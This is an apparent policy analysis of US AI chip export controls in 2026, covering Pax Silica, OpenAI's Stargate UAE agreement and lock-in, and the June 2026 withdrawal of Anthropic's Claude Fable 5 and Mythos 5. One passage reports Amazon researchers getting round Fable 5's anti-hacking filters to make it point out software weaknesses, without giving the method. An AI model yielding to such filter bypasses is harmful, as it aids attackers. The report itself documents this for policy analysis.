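Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, a new American rule made it harder for Singaporean companies to buy AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they report their activities. Microsoft can therefore import chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait.

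The rule also affects two other early members of Pax Silica, the UAE and Israel, so membership does not seem to protect a country from export controls. Holland & Knight's lawyers note that the rule requires licences for the UAE, except for deals between approved companies, and that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized", so their orders may face immediate disruption.

The same rule restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. The bureau also warned that it might lower the status of countries that tolerate evasion under American export controls. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) predicted that the concerns behind the AI Diffusion Rule would also motivate Trump's officials, and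 this has largely proved right. The administration objected to a published ranking of countries, but it still treats them differently depending on how much it trusts them.

A country can get more by negotiating, as Qatar did. On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described a deal for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Data centres must control who can enter or log in from abroad, and must check their customers' identities. The agreement follows similar deals with other Gulf states.

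If QAI's 100,000 chips are as powerful as the B200, QAI will get about 2.3 times the computing power of the doubled cap that Qatar could have had under the AI Diffusion Rule (100,000 × 36,000 ÷ 1.58 billion), though with an extra year to install it. The number of chips happens to match the doubled cap, but the cap was set in computing power, and chips have improved. American companies will operate two-thirds of the chips, so the old rule's preference for them remains.

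The Commerce Department links the agreement to an economic partnership with Qatar that it values at $1.2 trillion. That is more than five times Qatar's annual output, so the figure is probably more of an ambition than a plan. Still, few countries in the old middle group could offer investment on anything near that scale in return for chips.

China was in the bottom group, yet the US has approved many more chips for its companies than any cap in the middle group allowed. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested. But the disclosure listed major orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending the chips in question.

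| Buyer's country | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No cap | Not among the countries with new licence requirements |
| Poland, India | About 50,000 H100s to the end of 2027 | Not among the countries with new licence requirements |
| Singapore, Brazil | About 50,000 H100s to the end of 2027 | Licence required unless the company has an American parent |
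| Qatar | About 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with an agreement | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028, two-thirds for American operators |
| China | Licence required, normally refused | Licence required; 879,868 chips approved in six months |

Poland and India are clearly better off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule's cap, and they didn't have to give anything in return. The comparison is less clear for Singapore and Brazil, because the new rule sets no ceiling but requires permission. A company there might end up with more chips than the old cap allowed, or with none. Under the old rule, a government could work out years ahead how many chips its companies could buy. That number now depends on negotiations with American officials, which is better for countries that have something to offer and worse for those that mainly need to plan.

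Dropping the caps did not spread computing power more evenly; the American share of new supply kept rising while no cap was in force. Money, electricity and demand probably limited most countries more than American law did.

### Shared benefits and lock-in

American officials argue that everyone gains from these exports. They say a country without chip factories or frontier developers could spend a decade building its own AI industry, or it could buy a working system now, with finance and security included, and let local companies build on it. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* makes a similar case for the supply side. It argues that no country, including the United States, can produce everything AI needs, so separate agreements with each partner let all of them contribute what they do best. The argument is fairly strong where the alternative is no AI infrastructure at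 all. It is also compatible with Cardoso and Faletto's theory, which allows for growth under foreign control.

Critics see the same arrangements as a way to keep countries dependent. The Elcano Royal Institute describes Pax Silica as an attempt to draw a political and material boundary around the chip industry. It warns that Europe is in a weak bargaining position, despite being home to ASML, because it has no common policy on chips. Separate agreements weaken that position further because each partner negotiates with the United States alone.

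The exports programme raises the problem of lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. Suppose a health ministry buys all five layers from one consortium, and five years later another supplier offers an equally good system for $2 million a year less. If moving records, retraining staff and testing security again would cost $15 million, the ministry would need seven and a half years to recover the money, and by then the new chips would be out of date too. The ministry would probably stay, so its supplier could charge up to about $2 million a year more than a competitor without losing the contract.

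Lock-in would also strengthen Hirschman's influence effect by making the system harder to replace. One of the order's stated aims, worldwide adoption of American standards, would make it harder for buyers to switch, which gives the critics some support.

How far a package locks in its buyer depends on its design. Salesforce's agents can run on other companies' models, so a customer could replace the model fairly easily, but giving up the agents and the data system beneath them would be much harder. The new route for single deals allows a country to buy chips from one supplier and applications from another. Freely available Chinese models also help buyers avoid lock-in, at least for the model layer.

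Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign. A government can insist on the right to take its data if it leaves, to run other models on the same hardware, and to have its own engineers trained to operate the system. Countries with a serious Chinese offer are in the best position to win such terms, because the Commerce Department most wants American companies to succeed in those markets. This gives governments a reason to keep talking to China, which the State Department's draft letter was meant to discourage.

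## OpenAI's agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), an oil-exporting federation on the Persian Gulf, largely gave up the bargaining power it had from being able to turn to a Chinese supplier. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) quotes the UAE's ambassador in Washington as saying that the country is "all in on American tech".

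The best-known result is Stargate UAE, a group of data centres that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. The UAE has cheap energy, ample money to invest and a government that can build quickly, so few host states could bargain with a frontier developer from a stronger position.

### The terms of May 2025

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025, a programme through which it offers to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and set up funds for local start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries invest in Stargate, the project OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank started that January to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the first phase.

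The UAE became the first partner later that month. Under the main terms in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the country would get data centres able to draw 1 gigawatt (GW) of electricity, with the first 200 megawatts (MW) due in 2026, and would invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI called these "dual investments" but gave no figure for the UAE's investment in the American sites, so it is unclear whether the two sums would match. The UAE would also make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI had worked out the agreement with the US government and thanked President Trump for his support.

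The other partners are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. G42 and the Emirati state are therefore almost the same party. OpenAI has to satisfy that party and the US government, much as in Stopford and Strange's three-sided diplomacy.

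### Construction and power supply

Stargate UAE is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, which would have 5 GW of data centres on 26 square kilometres. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that people often confuse the two, and that in October 2026 everything after the first phase was still only planned.

The first phase was well under way by the summer. Some advanced chips had arrived by May. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that in August Khazna, which is constructing the buildings, said it had enclosed two 100 MW halls within about a year and would hand over capacity by the end of 2026. Khazna has an incentive to sound confident, however, and two months later The National still found it unclear how far the work had progressed.

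Reports also differ on the cost. Reuters puts the first gigawatt at $30 billion, while *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the UAE's AI minister gave "more than $30 billion" as the price of the whole 5 GW project. Reuters' version is more plausible, because $30 billion spread over 5 GW is $6 billion per gigawatt, which is too little to fill the buildings with advanced chips.

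A cluster that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (1 GW × 8,760 hours), almost three times what all the UAE's data centres used in 2025. The full campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. To meet this demand, state-backed companies are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver 1 GW day and night from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres. In the United States, a new AI campus can wait years for a grid connection. The Emirati government avoids much of this delay by planning the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together.

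### The Iranian strikes

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

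In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

Work on the first phase continued, but the plan for the rest changed. Reuters' sources expect a network of smaller sites across the country instead of one campus, with some data halls underground and the most sensitive military data perhaps inside mountains. The designers are adding drone interceptors, jamming equipment, and spare power and cooling. Every extra site needs its own grid connection and backup generators, and large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Spreading out the sites therefore makes computing in the UAE more expensive and may lower its quality.

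The war weakened the UAE's position because the country had attracted investors partly by being safe, and OpenAI can put its next data centre somewhere else. But the UAE also strengthened its position by helping the American war effort, and the US government cited that help when it relaxed chip controls in July.

### Licences and the "U.S. companies" clause

Until July 2026, exporters needed a licence for each sale of advanced chips to the UAE. Under the new terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, can receive the chips there without individual licences. No other state in the Middle East, including Israel, has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Combs's *US decision to raise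 UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, who heads G42's cloud division, Core42, argued that the change would strengthen AI security.

G42 and Core42 have the same exemption, but only until 6 April 2027. By then they must "become U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval. Other Emirati companies can apply too, and Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that American officials must review each request within 30 days. If G42 loses its approval, it can keep the chips it has but will need a licence for more.

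Hardly anyone seems to know what G42 would have to do to become a US company. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a requirement. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American owner. The US government may want a way out if technology leaks to China, or something to trade for Emirati investment. It may also want a stake in G42, since it has taken one in the chipmaker Intel. G42 says only that it will comply with all requirements.

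American ownership would damage part of G42's business. The company sells computing power to governments in the Middle East and Africa and promises that they will keep legal control over their data. If G42 were American, US law enforcement could demand that data under the Cloud Act. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the offer. The UAE hopes to rise in the hierarchy by supplying countries below it, and the clause could prevent it from doing so.

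The UAE has some leverage of its own. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake own shares in G42 and have influence in Washington. Emirati investors also hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the country has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

Private business ties may also matter. The US government said it would look favourably on chip licences involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had earlier used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the export rule. Nothing public shows that the investment influenced the rule. If it did, other countries could learn little from the UAE's success about how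 to get chips.

### Who controls each part

The UAE owns the site, but others control most of what it will need later. In a statement on security, OpenAI writes that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval. It also reviews the risks of each new deployment and accepts that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. OpenAI could therefore decline to run its best model in Abu Dhabi even after the data centres are finished.

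| Part | Who controls it | When the project needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | The UAE, largely through G42 | Once for each site |
| Electricity | Emirati state-backed utilities | Constantly |
| New chips | Nvidia and its suppliers | Every few years |
| Export permission | US Commerce Department | For each new supply of chips; G42's exemption ends in April 2027 |
| Model weights | OpenAI | Whenever the site runs OpenAI's models |
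| Model updates | OpenAI | With each new model |

Vernon's obsolescing bargain depends on the foreign company owning assets it cannot move, but in Abu Dhabi the host owns much of this immovable property. G42 leads the construction, and Emirati utilities are building the power stations. The UAE's investments in American data centres are also hard to withdraw, and the United States decides on the UAE's chip licences. The bargain could therefore work in reverse, with the UAE's position weakening as it spends more. Its best source of leverage is probably the money it has promised but not yet spent.

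The UAE will also have to keep buying chips. If chips last five years, a 1 GW cluster needs 200 MW of replacements every year to stay the same size, and many more new chips to stay near the frontier. The computing power of the leading machines grows 2.5-fold a year, so a cluster that matched the leader and then got no new chips for two years would have only 16 per cent of the leader's computing power (1 ÷ 2.5²).

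Losing American supplies would set the UAE back, but it could still use its old chips to run open-weight models or models developed in the country, such as Core42's Jais and an Abu Dhabi university's K2 Think.

### The comparison with oil

Gulf states have won contests with foreign companies before. In the first half of the twentieth century, foreign companies produced the region's oil under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over large areas of land. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares those companies with the ones now selling AI to governments. Aramco, then an American company in Saudi Arabia, presented its business as a partnership in building a modern nation, and Nvidia describes its work with governments in similar language. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, answered disputes over oil with complicated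 royalty formulas, which kept the argument on how much the company should pay rather than whether it should control the oil.

The balance changed in the 1970s. Abu Dhabi took 60 per cent of its main oil operations in 1974, and Saudi Arabia had bought out Aramco's American owners by 1980. These governments won because the companies needed oil that lay under the hosts' land. A finished well also kept producing for years, with technology that changed slowly. Oil states coordinated their production, so customers could not easily buy elsewhere. A 1962 UN resolution recognising peoples' permanent sovereignty over their natural resources also gave these governments a legal argument.

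Yew and colleagues admit that the analogy is weak on this point. Oil companies came to buy a resource, while AI companies present themselves as bringing one. A host country can hurt an oil company by stopping the flow of oil, but it may lose its own supply of models if it quarrels with OpenAI.

Electricity is the UAE's strongest source of leverage in this agreement. A forecast in The National suggests that by 2030 the world's data centres could need over 250 GW more than power grids can supply. The full 5 GW campus would meet no more than 2 per cent of that shortfall. Losing access to this electricity would be a setback for OpenAI, but no AI developer depends on the UAE as importers depended on Gulf oil in 1973.

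Even the oil states lacked full control after nationalisation. They still relied on foreign experts because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while research and engineering stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much technology a country absorbs. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, already scores its suppliers on local training, salaries and research. A similar measure for Stargate UAE would show whether Emirati engineers could run the site with other companies' software and models.

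Model updates and ageing chips will probably prevent a shift like that of the 1970s as long as AI keeps improving quickly. If progress slowed, a five-year-old data centre would have lost less of its value, and rival suppliers would have time to catch up. The UAE's position would then be more like that of an oil state with working wells.

### Power between companies and states

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that AI companies and states can each strengthen or weaken the other, by political, economic or technical means. It rejects the common assumption that one side can gain power only if the other loses it. A state can strengthen a company, for example with subsidies, or weaken it, as the EU does with fines and transparency rules. A company can strengthen a state, and the paper gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models follow Chinese censorship rules and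 are used in surveillance systems. A company can also weaken a state, as Meta did when foreign agents used its platforms to interfere in elections.

The Abu Dhabi agreement involves two states, whose relations with OpenAI together cover all four modes. The US government strengthens OpenAI with chip exemptions, and the Emirati government strengthens it with land, power and customers. OpenAI strengthens the US government by giving another country reasons to stay with American technology, and the Emirati government by giving its agencies better tools. The US government also limits OpenAI, which cannot supply a foreign data centre without American permission. OpenAI weakens the Emirati government to the extent that public services come to rely on models that the company can change or withdraw.

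This way of sorting the effects is useful, but it cannot show which effect is largest. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of power and do not track how each side later responds. Their example of a state strengthening companies is the American Stargate project, but MGX is one of its partners, so a foreign government is helping to fund the rise of American companies.

All three parties probably gained from the agreement. The US government seems to have gained the most control, because it can change the terms by issuing a new rule, while OpenAI and the UAE would have to persuade it to do so. OpenAI appears to accept this, since its stated principles for OpenAI for Countries include working closely with the US government and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. The agreement is evidence of a developer expanding abroad alongside its home state, but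 not of what would happen if the two disagreed.

### Other partnerships and "sovereign AI" for sale

OpenAI's other agreements require less of the host country. In Norway, the company and its partners promised local start-ups and researchers priority access to a new data centre, with spare capacity going to customers elsewhere in northern Europe. Many newer partnerships involve no data centre. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) announced programmes in health, cybersecurity and disaster response, and named Estonia, Greece, Jordan and Kazakhstan among the first partners in education. A school system that uses ChatGPT has no buildings or chips to lose, so it can stop using it more easily than the UAE can leave its agreement, unless its lessons and teacher training depend on ChatGPT.

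OpenAI's relationship with the UAE is deepening. In November 2026, OpenAI and G42 agreed to a multi-year partnership with ADNOC, the state oil company. According to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ADNOC will use OpenAI's software to plan oil fields, transport and sales together, and expects to make plans in hours that used to take months. Abu Dhabi took control of its oil through ADNOC, which will now rely partly on a foreign developer to manage that oil. ADNOC's staff will still make the key decisions, and the company has its own AI system, built on 50 years of its data, so it has a better alternative to OpenAI than most customers do.

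OpenAI competes with other companies to sell to governments that want control over AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) identifies 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", complete data centres that it can sometimes deliver within 90 days. Such sales reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Local telecoms companies often run the centres, so data can stay in the country, but the chips and much of the software come from Nvidia. One of its software licences starts at $4,500 per chip per year, so a country with 10,000 chips would pay $45 million a year at list price.

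Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell "sovereign" cloud services. One of Microsoft's lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and make their stored data unreadable to the company at any time. In Farrell and Newman's terms, this weakens the panopticon but leaves the chokepoint, because Microsoft can still stop the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the United States still has legal authority over the companies.

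Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these products often shift a country's dependence rather than end it. They do not think governments should refuse them, because no country can realistically make everything itself. They advise governments to look for products that widen a country's choices without cutting it off from the best models, for instance by using open-source AI. This seems sensible, although a government will sometimes have to choose between the best closed model and the freedom to leave its provider.

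### Whether the partnerships spread power

OpenAI argues that its partnerships spread the benefits of AI widely and discourage the concentration of power. It says people would be free to choose how they use AI, governments could not use it to amass control, and companies would compete in a free market. Countries would also have an alternative to AI from authoritarian states. The argument is strongest on benefits, since the UAE will have far more computing power than it could have without American chips, and its schools and companies will get tools they could not have built themselves.

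The UAE is an awkward first example of limits on government power, because its rulers are hereditary and its national security adviser controls the main AI company. In *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world*, Goldman quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who warned that partnerships with governments make it harder to protect people's rights against official demands. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the French developer Pleias, compared OpenAI's strategy to that of cloud companies, which gave customers free credits until they were locked in.

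Other critics worry more about the US government than about OpenAI. Gupta argues that countries without their own chips and models can only choose which form of dependence to accept, because American and Chinese companies answer to their home governments. During the Iran war, the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of the region from all customers, including foreign ones, at the White House's request. Gupta warns that a government could also have a developer slow its service down or quietly supply an older model, but doesn't claim that this has happened. A customer would notice a shutdown at once, but could prove that a model had become slightly worse only if it had already been testing the model regularly.

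## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to stop serving its best model to foreigners, just after the model had gone on sale around the world. Anthropic objected publicly but switched the model off the same evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

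### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic had been restricting access by choice since the spring. In early April it gave about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It didn't release the model to the public because it had no reliable way to stop attackers from using it. The chosen organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers find them. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing*, names 11 outside partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase.

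Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

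Twelve of the 14 countries had been in the top group of the AI Diffusion Rule, and the other two, India and Switzerland, had been in the middle group. Anthropic's choice of countries therefore looked much like the ranking that the Trump administration had dropped a year earlier. This may be because Anthropic had worked with the US government on the expansion, or because many of the companies that maintain widely used software are in these countries.

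On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anybody could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer filters, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

### The letter of 12 June

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's filters and got the model to point out weaknesses in software. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's chief executive called the treasury secretary and other officials to warn them.

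The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that the White House asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says that officials gave it only spoken evidence of a minor problem. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

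Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the Mythos or Fable models to any other country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). He made no exception for allies and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

This was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that certain exports now need a licence, effective immediately. The department usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, often after inviting comments. It had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. It doesn't have to publish them, so Anthropic's customers could not read this one until Bloomberg obtained it four days later.

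The order also covered "deemed exports". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing it to a Canadian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to Canada. Permanent residents are exempt, but the order still locked some of Anthropic's staff out of a model they had helped to build.

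Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses using the new models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time, because the order applied to the developer, not the platform.

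### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An export control on AI could apply to a model's parameters, to some of its answers, or to any use of it. Parameters fit the law best, but controlling only those, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done, would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff and not its foreign customers. Rozenshtein thinks some answers might also count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks. Lutnick's order was much broader and covered even a Canadian student asking for help with an essay.

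The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department used that rule to control access for every foreigner worldwide.

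The order also fits badly with one that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other partners get them. The section that creates the scheme expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Lutnick used other laws, so he did not strictly contradict the president, but Anthropic had little reason to expect a licence requirement so soon.

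Members of Congress asked the department in a letter on 18 June whether it had followed the required process for public notice (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, an American customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, but a lawsuit was too slow to help a customer who needed the model in June.

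### The return of access

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to approved American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at an approved power company in the United States, but not at a power company in France. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for everybody, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

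The department lifted the remaining controls for every country on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But American organisations got Mythos 5, the stronger version, back first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company was still working with the government to give access to its other partners, including foreign ones.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new filter that, in more than 99 per cent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon had found, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised to let officials test important new models before release, tell them quickly about serious misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which might well have left customers in other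 countries unsure how they would be affected.

The order may have done little for security. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and found that they could identify the same weaknesses. If so, the people the government was worried about already had the ability it was trying to control. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also says the Commerce Department's testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

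### What allies lost and what they did

British politicians gave the most specific accounts of the losses. Al Carns, a member of parliament, wrote that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it, according to Tom's Hardware. Another member, Tom Tugendhat, spoke of dozens of hospitals and companies. Few can have relied on Fable 5 for anything essential, because it had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the losses. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test the filters before the release, but British users still lost access.

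*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. President Macron called for a joint French and Indian effort.

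Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence but had "never really felt" it. She also doubted that Europe should spend heavily to match American models if the gap in capability was only a few percentage points. Her argument is reasonable for most uses of AI but less persuasive in cybersecurity, where a slightly better model may find a flaw that the defender's model missed.

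The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) links the shutdown to earlier, smaller ones. In 2019 the American company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela because of an order by President Trump. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, and he then lost access to American digital services. The council warns that hosting data and computing power in France would not prevent another shutdown. It wants European public bodies to favour European suppliers, and governments to reserve some publicly funded computing power for frontier research. It also sees a chance to recruit foreign developers who work for American companies.

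There is much less evidence of what governments changed. The European Commission published a large package of measures on chips, cloud computing and AI on 3 June, but this was nine days before the shutdown. The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Officials had presumably been preparing to sign for some time, but a government turning away from American technology would probably have waited.

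Some American commentators expected customers to leave. An article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that European and Asian customers began looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries may turn to Chinese AI instead. Testing these claims requires usage figures that include Chinese open-weight models, because politicians' complaints don't show whether anybody switched.

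### The restrictions on GPT-5.6

That month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026).

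OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to release it in stages, but had not expected such strict limits. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepts the arrangement as a short-term step but argues that it should not become normal. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on its developer forum.

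OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and the Commerce Department had not sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received. But officials had forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw two models two weeks earlier, which must have made the request harder to refuse. OpenAI's foreign customers could keep using GPT-5.5, so none of their software stopped working. A delayed release is less noticeable than a withdrawal, but it also leaves users behind the companies that the government has approved.

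### Limits set by developers

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic also refused its own government's demand for unrestricted use of its models. The demand came from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic refused because it did not want the military to use the models to automate weapons or carry out mass surveillance. The department then blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The case was still in court in June.

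This dispute makes it harder to tell why the government acted against Fable 5. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, celebrated the June order and said it proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to put similar export controls on models with comparable abilities. Both facts suggest the order was meant to punish Anthropic. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later count against that explanation, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. But the government made a request of OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched, whereas it issued its order to Anthropic after Fable 5 was already out.

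Anthropic restricted itself again in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse improved. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had led to these decisions. A developer that slows down alone has little effect if its competitors carry on. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

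The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is harder to classify. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies accepted these commitments without a legal order, but they had seen from the June letter what the government could do if it was dissatisfied.

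| Model | Who set the limit | Who could use it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | From April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Nobody outside Anthropic | 12 June to 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then also the Commerce Department | A few partners, then only approved American organisations | Government controls from 12 to 30 June |
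| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 approved companies | 26 June to 9 July |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | Anthropic | No general release | From November 2026, until its filters improve |

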